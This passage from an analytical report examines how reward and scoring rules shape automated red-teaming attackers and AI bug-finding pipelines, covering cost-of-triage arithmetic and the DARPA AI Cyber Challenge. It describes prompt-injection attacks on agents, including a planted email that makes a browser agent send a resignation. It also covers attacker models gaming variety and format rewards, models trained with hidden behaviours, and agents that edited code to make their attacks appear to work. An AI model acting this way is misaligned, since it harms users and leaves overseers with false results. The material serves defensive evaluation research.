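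An attacker can also specialise in an easy target. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained an attacker to hijack agents, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target, and it succeeded in 100% of tests against that model. Against nine other models, it had a success rate of 2% or less on seven, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. The attacks were almost useless for testing most of the stronger models, despite the attacker's perfect training score.

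### Rewards for variety

Researchers first tried to prevent repetition by rewarding variety directly. Curiosity-driven red teaming gave the attacker a bonus for attacks unlike its earlier ones. Instead of training an attacker, Rainbow Teaming searched for stronger attacks to fill each cell in a grid of attack styles and types of harm. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are trained to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If one attack pattern had an average reward of 0.62 and another 0.52, an ideal GFlowNet would produce them in a ratio of about six to five, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to favour the first almost exclusively.

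In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI gave an attacker model a wide range of goals and rewarded it for new styles of attack. They had it write several attacks in a row and rewarded it for making each one different. In a test on prompt injections, a version without this multi-step training succeeded in about 32% of attempts. The multi-step version was almost as varied as a model they had only prompted with an example.

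Wen and colleagues later showed how easily an attacker can game such rewards. They trained attackers with different similarity measures as an additional reward, then scored the attacks on all the measures. Lower values mean the attacks appear more varied.

| Reward for variety | Shared wording (BLEU) | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to a language model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
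| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Less shared wording | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Lower embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Language model's verdict | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Shared wording and embeddings | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Every attacker improved on the measure used in its reward, but when the researchers read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy. One attacker varied capital letters and word choices, and another put an irrelevant question before an otherwise unchanged attack. The irrelevant questions also lowered the language model's similarity score to 0.01, although that attacker had trained only on embeddings. Agreement between two automated measures is therefore weak evidence that attacks use different strategies.

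Padmakumar and colleagues gave the attacker a bonus for attacks unlike a fixed set written by the untrained model. In one set-up, the attacks became more varied and the attacker did better on new goals. In another, which had been their best without the bonus, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. An attacker could also earn the bonus without varying its attacks, by repeating a single one that differs from the fixed set.

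Making the attacker's word choices more random did not solve the problem either. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a bonus for randomness, which helped slightly but was hard to tune. They also tried a method that kept word choices random throughout training, but it left the dominant strategy unchanged. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead, but have not tested this.

Developers can also get variety without rewarding it. Padmakumar and colleagues gave their attacker about 36,000 different instructions, each with a specific goal and a suggested disguise. The trained attacker's successful attacks were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Wen and colleagues found that separate training runs sometimes settled on different strategies, so several narrow attackers may together cover more strategies than a single attacker with a variety bonus. Running several attackers costs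 more, and someone still has to check whether the different strategies exploit different flaws.

### Comparing reward designs

An invented example shows how the choice of reward could affect the shop's attacker. The attacker can use 100 attempts in one of four ways. In the last column, a minor flaw counts for 1 point, a medium one for 4 and a serious one for 16.

| How the attacker spends 100 attempts | Marked successes | Groups with different wording | Verified successes | Verified causes | Causes weighted by severity |
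|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provoking replies that the judge misreads | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewording one medium-severity order leak | 60 | 40 | 60 | 1 | 4 |
| Looking for minor flaws | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Looking for a serious flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

If the shop rewards each attempt that the judge marks as a success, the attacker scores most by fooling the judge. If it rewards different wording or verified successes, the attacker does best by rewording the order leak. Counting each verified cause once favours minor flaws, and only the score in the last column makes it worthwhile to search for a serious one. Severity weights would not be enough if repeats still counted, because 60 verified copies of the order leak would score 240 points.

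Automated verification is practical for attacks on agents. Wen and colleagues' software checks whether the target took the intended action with the right details, so the attacker gets no reward for a reply that only sounds compliant. Automated verification cannot prevent repetition, as the results from Wen and colleagues and from Kachman show. Human verification is too slow for training. Tava's three earlier runs recorded 28,012 successes, and checking each for five minutes would take a person more than 2,300 hours.

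Rewarding distinct causes is harder because developers can't repair the target after every attack to see which other attacks stop working. When the target is an agent, they could approximate a cause by the tool the agent misused and the action it took, and reward only the first success for each combination. Rewording a successful attack would then earn nothing. But two flaws in the same tool might count as one, and the attacker would get no reward for finding the second.

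Severity weights need a judge too, usually a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' reward partly measured severity, because it depended on how harmful and detailed the reply was. An attacker trained on such a reward may learn to get replies that only appear dangerous.

### Penalties for false reports

In the experiments so far, the software scores every attempt, and the attacker cannot decide that a result is too doubtful to report. Suppose it could. A true report earns 1 point, a false one costs k points, and saying nothing earns 0. If the attacker has a confidence of p that a finding is real, the expected reward for reporting it is:

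p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

The expected score of a report is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). This is the bounty hunter's threshold with a reward of 1 and no cost for writing the report. Without a penalty, k is 0 and every report is worth sending. With k = 1, the attacker should report findings it considers more than 50% likely to be real, and with k = 4, those above 80%.

The rule works only if the attacker's confidence is accurate. At k = 4, an attacker that is 90% confident in each of its findings would report them all, and if half were false, it would lose an average of 1.5 points per finding. Further training should reduce this overconfidence, since those losses make similar reports less likely.

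An attacker's incentive to bluff, or send a report it knows is false, also depends on how well the checker judges reports. If the checker accepts a share f of false reports of a certain type, bluffing with that type has an expected reward of f − (1 − f) × k, which is positive when f is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty (k = 0), the expected reward is positive if the checker ever accepts such a report. At k = 4, it is positive only if the checker accepts more than 80% of them. A penalty therefore removes the incentive to exploit most of the checker's errors, but an attacker could still learn to produce the few types of false report that nearly always pass.

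Penalising failed attempts can discourage an attacker from searching. If it takes 100 attempts on average to find a serious flaw worth 1 point, a penalty of 0.05 for each failure subtracts about 5 points, so an attacker that is free to stop would score higher by not searching. A penalty for false reports subtracts nothing during the same search, as long as the attacker doesn't report its failed attempts as flaws.

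In ordinary GRPO training, a fixed penalty for failure has no effect if the attacker must always attack and can only succeed or fail. Changing the reward for failure from 0 to −1 doubles both the gap between success and failure and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The penalty matters once a third outcome is possible, such as declining to attack.

A small reward for something other than a successful attack can have a large effect. When Wen and colleagues gave their attacker a bonus for putting its attack in the right format, it learned the format and neglected the attack, even when the bonus was small. GRPO's scaling probably explains this. When all the attacks in a group fail, the format bonus is the only difference between their scores, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that difference count as much as a real success would have. Padmakumar and colleagues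 also scored badly formatted output 0.2 points below a failed attack, but did not report this problem. Their untrained attacker already succeeded about a third of the time, so real successes were probably common enough to outweigh the difference in format.

### When almost every attempt earns nothing

Rewarding only verified and severe findings removes several of these distortions, but it leaves the attacker with very little to learn from. Suppose the judge marks 5% of attempts as successes, a fifth of those are real, and a tenth of the real ones are severe. Only one attempt in 1,000 then earns a reward. A group of attacks is useful for training only if it contains both a rewarded and an unrewarded attempt. If each of K attempts has a chance s of earning a reward, the chance of a useful group is:

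1 − s^K − (1 − s)^K

With 16 attempts per group, this is 56% when any marked success counts and 1.6% when only verified, severe ones do. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a leading model resists every early attack and training never starts. Wen and colleagues found that plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but stayed near zero against well-defended models, even after long training.

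An attacker can learn to beat a difficult target by training against an easier one at the same time. In one experiment, the targets were GPT-4o and the easier Llama. An attack earned the full reward if it worked on both and part of it if it worked on one, so the attacker could learn from its successes against Llama until some of its attacks began to work on GPT-4o. The trained attacker succeeded in 98% of tests against GPT-4o, while one trained only on Llama never succeeded. *PISmith* (2026) objects that joint training costs more and still performs poorly on difficult benchmarks.

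Another approach is a curriculum, which starts with easier tasks. *Climbing the Hill* uses one to train attackers against leading models. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attacker on single messages before using it to train a target. When they skipped this step, the average success rate of one set of jailbreaks against the finished target rose from 22% to 32%, apparently because the untrained attacker was too weak to train the target well. The results varied widely between runs.

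Developers can also give partial credit. Bullwinkel and colleagues score each message in a conversation from 0 to 1, so an attacker can learn from a reply that only partly complies. *Learning to Inject* (2026) explains that this is difficult for attacks on agents because a target may appear more willing to comply without being any closer to making the exact tool call the attacker needs. The paper's method instead compares each new attack with the best one so far. It succeeded in 22% of tests against a model trained to resist prompt injection, where standard attack templates never succeeded.

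All these methods reward something easier than the real aim, so they can bring back the preference for easy targets or convincing but harmless replies. Developers could reduce that risk by using partial rewards early in training, then rewarding only verified findings once those become common enough.

### Attackers trained to test deployed agents

Companies now use trained attackers on their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that tests Atlas's browser agent, which can read web pages and act on the user's behalf. Rewards are rare and arrive late, because a successful attack may require the agent to take many steps. OpenAI therefore lets the attacker try a draft in a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. This record gives the attacker much more information than a pass or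 fail, and the attacker can use it to discard failed drafts or revise them several times before submitting a final version.

According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red teaming found simple failures, such as a single unintended tool call. OpenAI's attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks with tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that the company's human testers had not. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI released a newly trained version of the agent in response. The company does not say how many distinct flaws the attacker found or how many of its apparent successes were false.

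By July 2026, OpenAI had another in-house attacker, GPT-Red. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that the company used GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection and that it considers the attacker too effective to release.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains one attacker for precision and another for volume and then compares what they find. Tava varied the target's training and the attacker's learning rate but always used the same reward, so the evidence that the reward causes repetition is indirect. Wen and colleagues changed the reward, but they measured similarity and success rates, not how many separate flaws the attacks exposed. The studies also don't test whether a penalty for false reports would make an attacker more accurate or just less likely to report.

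A direct test would train copies of one attacker against the same target, with the same number of attempts and different rewards. People who did not know which attacker had produced each finding would then check whether it was real, what caused it and how serious it was. The test would need several runs for each reward, because runs can differ widely by chance. Two of Tava's runs had identical settings for the first two rounds, yet their diversity differed by 16 percentage points by the end of the second.

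## How do different scoring rules rank the same pipelines?

Owners also use scores to choose between finished pipelines, and different scoring rules can rank the same pipelines differently. In an invented example, three pipelines have each tested the same target once. The target has 200 real flaws, five of them severe.

- Pipeline A files 1,000 reports. Of these, 100 describe real, distinct flaws, four of them severe.
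- Pipeline B files 100 reports. Sixty describe real, distinct flaws, three of them severe.
- Pipeline C files six reports. All six describe real, distinct flaws, two of them severe.

| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,000 | 100 | 6 | A, B, C |
| Precision | 10% | 60% | 100% | C, B, A |
| Recall | 50% | 30% | 3% | A, B, C |
| F1 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.06 | B, A, C |
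| F0.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.13 | B, C, A |
| Severe flaws found | 4 | 3 | 2 | A, B, C |

Each pipeline comes first on at least one measure, but a pipeline can raise most of these scores without becoming more useful. A could double its count by filing every report twice. B could probably reach 100% precision by filing only its highest-confidence report. A pipeline that reported a flaw in every one of a program's 10,000 functions would have full recall, and its precision would be 2% if each flaw were in a different function. The number of severe flaws is harder to inflate, but only if someone independent rates their severity.

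### What an F-score rewards

Since a pipeline can maximise precision or recall by giving up the other, researchers often combine the two in an F-score:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

F1, where β is 1, weights them equally. F0.5 gives more weight to precision, which Conde and colleagues consider useful when avoiding false positives matters more than finding everything. The same formula is easier to interpret in counts:

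Fβ = (1 + β²) × real findings / (reports filed + β² × flaws in the target)

For B, F1 is 2 × 60 / (100 + 200), or 0.40. Every extra report adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction, but only a real one adds to the top. Another report therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of being real is above Fβ / (1 + β²). For B, this threshold is 20% under F1 and 40% under F0.5.

The threshold falls as the score falls, so a low-scoring pipeline can raise its score even with reports that are unlikely to be real. For A, the threshold is about 8% under F1 and just under 10% under F0.5. Since 10% of A's reports are real, filing more reports of the same quality would slightly raise both scores. If A filed another 1,000 and found the remaining 100 flaws, its F1 would rise from 0.17 to 0.18, and staff would have 900 more bad reports to reject.

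F-scores also weight all flaws equally. If C had found ten additional minor flaws instead of its two severe ones, its F1 would have risen from 0.06 to 0.13. Both scores depend on recall, which owners can rarely measure on a live product.

### Charging for triage

A more direct method gives each flaw a value and subtracts the cost of checking the reports. Let a severe flaw be worth 100 points, a minor one 1 point, and the check of any report cost t points. The three pipelines are then worth:

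A: 4 × 100 + 96 × 1 − 1,000t = 496 − 1,000t

B: 3 × 100 + 57 × 1 − 100t = 357 − 100t

C: 2 × 100 + 4 × 1 − 6t = 204 − 6t

| Cost per check (t) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 396 | 347 | 203 |
| 1 | −504 | 257 | 198 |
| 3 | −2,504 | 57 | 186 |

A is best when t is below about 0.15, B is best from there to about 1.63, and C is best above that. If a minor flaw is worth one hour of a checker's time, these thresholds are about nine minutes and one hour 38 minutes per report. The curl team spent between 1.5 and 12 hours on each report in 2025, and C is best for almost all of that range.

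The value of a severe flaw shifts both thresholds. If it is worth V points, A is best up to t = (V + 39)/900, then B up to t = (V + 53)/94. With V at 1,000 instead of 100, A stays best until a check takes 69 minutes. A bank that could lose every customer's data through one flaw might choose A, while a volunteer project that mostly receives minor bugs chooses C. The right rule depends on how long a check takes and how much a severe flaw is worth, and precision, recall and F-scores include neither.

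Sellers can game this rule by choosing its inputs. The maker of A would assume that severe flaws are extremely valuable and that a check takes five minutes. Owners can prevent this by setting both values from their own past reports before they see any results.

The calculation also assumes that staff can read every report if the owner is willing to pay. Suppose they have time for only 100, and read them in random order. From A they would get ten real flaws on average, 0.4 of them severe, with a 66% chance of finding no severe flaw. From B they would get all 60 real flaws, including the three severe ones. C has only six reports to read. With the same values as before, and reading time already paid for, C is the best choice for a team that can read up to 57 reports, B for 58 to about 720, and A beyond that.

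Sorting the reports first would help A more than the others. The security company Theori (2025) does this in its bug-finding system. Some of the system's reports come from Infer, a static analyser, which looks for bugs by examining code without running it. About 99.9% of Infer's reports were false by Theori's criteria. A language model therefore estimates how likely each report is to be real, for about $0.001 per report, and a more thorough agent examines only the top 20%, for about $0.50 each.

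At Infer's error rate, 10,000 reports would contain about ten real flaws. Examining every report would cost $5,000, or $500 per flaw. The two-stage method would cost $1,010, or $101 per flaw if all ten are in the top 20%. If the first stage were no better than chance, only two would be in the top 20%, and each would cost $505. The saving per flaw therefore depends entirely on how well the cheap first score ranks the reports, and the system loses any real flaw that this score ranks below the top 20%.

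### How many false alarms people tolerate

Staff may also stop reading a tool's reports if too many are wrong. Companies that made static analysers learned this long before language models wrote bug reports. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block et al., 2010) describes selling one at Coverity. Problems arose easily once more than 30% of its reports were false. Developers ignored the tool and, because they distrusted it, dismissed complicated real bugs as false too. Coverity aimed for less than 20% false reports in its established checks.

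The first few reports mattered most, and about three false ones in a row could turn people against the tool. If the reports were in random order, a reader's first three would all be false 73% of the time with A and 6% of the time with B.

Google used a stricter standard. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer chooses not to act on it, even if the warning is correct. Checks that appeared during code review had to keep effective false positives below 10%, so a tool could fail even if everything it reported was true.

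Only C would meet either company's limit. But the limits are rules of thumb for tools that commented on everyday code, where most warnings were worth little. A security team looking for a flaw worth 100 minor ones has good reason to accept more false reports. A toolmaker can also meet a limit by dropping the checks that find difficult bugs. When Coverity had to choose between finding more bugs and avoiding false reports, it usually chose to avoid false reports.

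### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, built an accuracy penalty into its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), some of whom competed, analyse the final in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing flaws in open-source software without human help. The scored projects contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted.

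The scoring guide from AIxCC (2025), the competition's organisers, awards up to 2 points for a proof (an input that triggers a flaw), up to 6 for a patch and up to 1 for a correct verdict on a flaw report that the organisers supply. Teams could gain more points by linking a proof to the right patch or report, and lose points for a wrong link. The value of proofs, patches and verdicts fell by half as the deadline approached. The organisers then multiplied a team's points on each software project by its accuracy multiplier:

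accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

r = accurate submissions / (accurate submissions + inaccurate submissions)

| Accuracy (r) | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 |
| 60% | 0.974 |
| 50% | 0.938 |
| 40% | 0.870 |
| 25% | 0.684 |
| 10% | 0.344 |

If each real flaw in the three-pipeline example earned 2 points and every other report were inaccurate, A would score 69, B 117 and C 12. F1 ranks the pipelines in the same order.

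Because of the fourth power, a team's first mistakes barely lower its score. A team that was wrong half the time on a project lost only about 6% of its points there, although *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, describes the effect of false submissions as significant. Guessing could therefore raise a team's score. If a team with ten accurate submissions worth 40 points adds ten guessed patches and only one is correct, it gains 6 points, its accuracy drops to 55%, and it ends up with 44 points after the multiplier. A team with no points on a project could not lose any by guessing, and one correct patch among 20 wrong ones could still earn it about 1 point. The organisers admitted that the formula might have loopholes, and their guide forbids teams to exploit it without addressing real flaws.

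Teams adapted to the details of the scoring rules. Repeating a working proof did not reduce accuracy, so every team submitted proofs as soon as it had them. All the teams tried to filter out repeats, but one malfunctioning system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Redundant patches did count as inaccurate, so four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop all their proofs. One of them, Shellphish, also waited at least an hour before submitting any patches.

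The teams disagreed most about whether to patch suspected flaws that they could not trigger. Trail of Bits, one of the finalists, published *AIxCC finals* (2025) before the results, drawing on interviews with all seven teams. Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta never submitted such patches. Theori allowed itself up to two for every patch supported by a proof. According to Zhang and colleagues, Theori also held them back for at least 45 minutes and considered how well its earlier patches had done.

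The rules also gave teams a way to lower their rivals' accuracy. A patch counted as accurate only if it stopped every known proof of the flaw, including proofs from other teams. Trail of Bits therefore built its system to look for proofs that might break other teams' patches. This tested each patch more rigorously, but it also made a team's accuracy depend partly on its opponents.

The table shows the five teams with the highest final scores.

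| Team | Accurate patches | Points lost to the multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 84% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 79% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 32% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 |

Without the multiplier, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0, so accuracy decided second place. In its account of the final, Team Atlanta applies the formula to Theori's overall accuracy of 44.4% and gets a multiplier of 0.90, a 10% loss. Theori actually lost about 7%, because the organisers calculated the multiplier separately for each project and most of Theori's invalid submissions came in bursts on a few projects.

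Team Atlanta also credits Theori with three correct patches for flaws it had not triggered. These were worth at most 18 points before any bonus for linking, about as much as the whole penalty. Theori may therefore have come close to breaking even by submitting patches for such flaws, especially since false proofs caused part of the penalty.

Team Atlanta finished 182 points ahead of Theori, but the difference in penalties accounts for only 16 of those points, so the scores do not support Team Atlanta's claim that its conservative strategy was decisive. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems largely stopped scoring partway through, possibly because one very large project filled their disks, while Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven phases.

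Caution also made teams miss some correct answers. The organisers sent out 13 flaw reports for assessment, eight valid and five invalid. Three teams mainly confirmed a report when they had a matching proof of their own, so they could not identify the invalid ones, and Trail of Bits submitted only one verdict. The teams Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on language models to judge the reports, got nine and ten of the 13 right respectively and earned the most points for this task. Outside this task, strict checking also led some systems to discard valid proofs of one flaw, because they tested each proof once and the flaw crashed the program only on the second run.

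A high accuracy rate is only as reliable as the test used to measure it. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues had two coding agents repair the competition's flaws, then asked experts to read the patches. The experts found that 20 of the first agent's 53 patches and 26 of the second agent's 57 were wrong despite passing every automated check. Some stopped the crash without repairing its cause. A pipeline scored only by automated checks can earn full credit for patches like these.

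### Reporting several measures side by side

An evaluator can also publish several measures and let each owner choose among them. Conde and colleagues' 2026 evaluation of AI agents that attack web applications reports precision, recall, F-scores, duplicates, severity, variety of flaws, cost and running time. It tested one general coding agent, Claude Code, and two specialised agents, PentAGI and Strix. The table compares the best four combinations of agent and language model with Claude Code, in percentage points.

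| Agent and model | F1 | F0.5 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PentAGI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.4 | −7.8 | −1.5 | −11.5 |
| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | −14.5 | −9.5 | −15.4 | +0.8 |
| Strix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −16.8 | −7.5 | −18.8 | +14.2 |

Strix ranks last on F1, second on F0.5 and first on precision. The evidence that it ranks higher on F0.5 than on F1 is weak, because each combination had only three runs and none of the differences in F0.5 is statistically significant. Strix's lead over Claude Code in precision is significant (p = 0.04), and so is Claude Code's lead over Strix in recall (p = 0.005).

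Conde and colleagues suggest that an owner could set a minimum precision and then choose the agent with the highest recall above it. Claude Code's precision was 81%, so it would be chosen with a minimum of 80%. With a minimum of 90%, only Strix would qualify, at about 95%. In the invented example, a minimum of 50% selects B and a minimum of 90% selects C. A pipeline could reach the minimum by padding its list with correct but harmless observations. B would reach 90% by adding 300 of them, if the evaluator counted them as real.

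Their severity score gives 3, 15, 30 or 50 points to each real flaw, depending on its CVSS band, and deducts nothing for false positives. PentAGI ranked first on this score and also produced the most false positives. If the severe flaws in the invented example were Critical and the rest Low, pipeline A would rank first with 488 points, followed by B with 321 and C with 112. A score like this is useful only alongside precision or a triage cost, because a pipeline can raise it by reporting everything that might be severe.

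Duplicates do not lower precision because Conde and colleagues count them separately. An agent with ten real findings, two false ones and eight duplicates would have a precision of 83%, but only half of its reports would describe a new flaw. Claude Code, which led on both F-scores, produced a relatively high number of duplicates.

The length of a run can also change the result. In one of Claude Code's runs, false positives accumulated quickly in the second half while real findings levelled off. Stopping earlier would have improved its precision with little loss of recall. Evaluators should therefore fix the stopping point in advance so that developers can't choose whichever one gives the best score.

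The evaluators also have a commercial interest, because their company, Ethiack, sells a competing agent called Hackian. The paper does not include Hackian, but Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* reports that it beat Claude Code on F1 by 12.28% with the same language model. The company acknowledges that readers should distrust such a claim and has published its method, targets and list of flaws so that others can repeat the test. The published list also lets developers tune their agents to the three applications. Ethiack's *Strategy is Key* extends the comparison to newer models running inside Hackian, and Claude Opus 5 leads overall.

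### Six measures for attacks on language models

Wei and colleagues report six measures for their red-teaming pipeline. The last column gives a way to improve each one without better findings.

| Measure | What it counts | A way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | Distinct validated flaws per unit of time | Look only for easy, minor flaws |
| Coverage | Threat categories with at least one success | Find one flaw in each category and stop |
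| Severity distribution | Spread of a combined severity score | Favour flaws that do well on the score's other parts |
| False-positive rate | Errors in a sample that experts check | Report only the most obvious failures |
| Reproducibility rate | How often a flaw recurs in new trials | Leave out rare failures |
| Novelty | Distance from known attacks | Put a known attack in unusual wording |

The combined severity score is itself a weighted average of four ratings from 1 to 10:

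score = 0.4 × severity + 0.2 × breadth + 0.2 × novelty + 0.2 × reproducibility

Wei and colleagues call a flaw high-severity if it scores at least 7, as 21 of their 47 flaws did. But a flaw with a severity of 5 and a 9 on everything else scores 7.4, while one with the maximum severity of 10 and a 4 on everything else scores 6.4. A pipeline can therefore increase its number of "high-severity" flaws by finding new and reliable ways to cause moderate harm.

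Which version of the pipeline ranks best also depends on whether the measure is detection accuracy or the number of flaws found. A simple version that just matched fixed patterns had the highest accuracy, at 92%, but found only 22 flaws in three of the six categories. The full version was 89% accurate and found 47 flaws, more than twice as many, across all six.

Search efficiency, which Wei and colleagues appear to measure as flaws found per 100 prompts, fell sharply when they removed the limit on prompts. If that is their measure, doubling the limit to 2,000 prompts added only two flaws, and removing it added three more but took roughly 2,700 further prompts. Even so, prompts are cheap, and the longer search could have been well worth running if even one of the five extra flaws was severe.

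## When is a noisy pipeline worth more than a precise one?

In the comparison of three invented pipelines, pipeline A found one more severe flaw than pipeline B but produced 860 more false reports. That may be worthwhile if the extra flaw is serious enough, or if software can remove most of the false reports before anyone reads them.

### The cost of a miss

*Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) describes the principle of never dismissing a real vulnerability, which guided the report queues Ellis helped build at Bugcrowd. Checking a false report takes about an hour, while dismissing a true one leaves the flaw in place and discourages the researcher from reporting again. The next person to find the flaw may not report it. If a check costs $100 and leaving a flaw in place would cost $1 million on average, even a report with one chance in 10,000 of being right is worth checking.

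The weakness of this argument is that when a team's queue is full, checking one report means leaving another unread. Ellis cites a Microsoft talk which said that reports had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. An engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem did not exist, so these empty reports still took at least 2,400 hours a month, compared with 420 if 42% of the earlier 1,000 reports were empty. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, but says the queues built on it can't cope with so many plausible false reports.

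### Minor flaws that combine

Suppose the shop's agent confirms whether an order number exists, and another flaw lets anyone with a valid order number change the delivery address. Each flaw is minor, but an attacker can combine them to steal parcels. Noumi and colleagues point out that a pipeline which never links its findings will miss every vulnerability that arises only when flaws are combined.

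Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that over-reports on purpose for this reason. Its search agents flag subtle weaknesses that an attacker might chain together, and later stages filter the results. By June 2026, the search agents had produced 20,799 candidates, of which about 12,057 survived a first check. Findings from another tool brought the total to 13,841. A different model then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 misdirected or low-risk findings, which left 7,245 for engineers. Every confirmed finding needs a test that demonstrates it on the original code, because agents sometimes edited the code to make their attacks work. Cloudflare does not say how many of the 7,245 the engineers accepted, or how many were part of a chain.

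False findings make chains much harder to find, because both findings in a pair have to be real. A's 1,000 reports form 499,500 possible pairs, and both reports are real in only 1% of them. B's 100 reports form 4,950 pairs, and both are real in 36%. The possibility of chains is therefore a good reason to keep minor findings only if they are real.

### Weak signals as a guide

A doubtful finding may be useless as a report but still help testers decide where to look. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) applies this idea to prompts that have not yet caused a failure. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five of its first five tries, so it often looks the same as one that almost never fails. The paper proposes that failure rates follow patterns across prompts. If so, testers could use a few tries at each prompt to predict which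 of the prompts that passed are worth testing many more times.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that weak signals can help. The researchers trained language models to have hidden behaviours and asked an AI investigator to identify them. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the model discussed specific laws. When the investigator could only chat with one version of this model, it identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight when it also had a tool that shows which concepts are active inside the model. The tool pointed to regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator then asked questions that revealed the behaviour.

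Other signals made the investigator worse. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate across the benchmark was 22.3%, compared with 35.5% using chat alone. Weak signals therefore help an automated search only if enough of them are right, because false leads use up its time just as false reports use up staff time.

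### Precision from easy findings

A pipeline can achieve high precision by reporting only flaws that staff already know about or that are easy to prove. Cloudflare found that a single run of its first tool caught only about half the bugs that several runs caught together, and mostly the simpler ones. Precision does not count the bugs a run misses.

Reporting few findings does not guarantee precision either. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, ran four code scanners on 2,740 test cases, of which 52% contained a real flaw. Joern, the scanner that flagged the fewest cases, found only 8% of the flaws, and its precision was 55%, barely better than picking cases at random. CodeQL flagged more than ten times as many cases and did better on both measures, finding 97% of the flaws with a precision of 60%.

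Owners can discourage easy findings by giving no credit for known flaws, as most bug bounties do with duplicates. But they still have to measure recall to learn whether a pipeline is avoiding difficult flaws.

### Can automated triage make volume cheap?

If software can reject false reports for a few cents each, a pipeline can search noisily and still send people a short, accurate list. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested this kind of filtering on 433 warnings about Tencent's software, 328 of them false. Developers typically spent 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, while the language-model methods tested cost at most $0.12 per warning. The best method, which combines a language model with conventional code analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings. If it had kept every real bug, precision would have risen from 24%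 to at least 84%. Du and colleagues describe its recall as high.

Xiong and Zhang found that some triage systems reject a large share of real flaws. They gave several AI agents 50 warnings from real Java projects and asked which were false. Nineteen of the warnings were real. The table shows four combinations of agent software and language model.

| Triage system | False warnings removed | Real flaws kept | Precision afterwards |
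|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek Chat | 39% | 100% | 50% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 89% | 63% |
| Aider, Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 79% | 68% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 93% | 33% | 75% |

The system with the highest precision discarded two-thirds of the real flaws. The sample is small and the models date from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. Results also vary with the software under test. On 50 warnings about C and C++ programs, another agent using Claude Sonnet 4 removed 21 of 22 false warnings and rejected only one of 28 real flaws.

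Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes the software company's daily use of automated triage. The company received more than 1,390 bounty reports in the first half of 2026, and a typical one takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. Its AI system analyses a report for about $2, and a second AI review challenges the result. In a test on 764 old reports, the system's decision matched the human one 85% of the time. Five rounds of adjustment on a sample of 300 raised its precision from 52% to 68%, but tests on the full history then showed that it wrongly rejected real reports of cross-site scripting, a common type of web flaw.

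As with automated judges, overall agreement does not show how many real reports the system would reject. If 15% of reports were valid, a system that rejected every report would also reach 85% agreement. Elastic reduces the risk of losing real reports by having a person make every final decision, although the system's verdict may influence that person.

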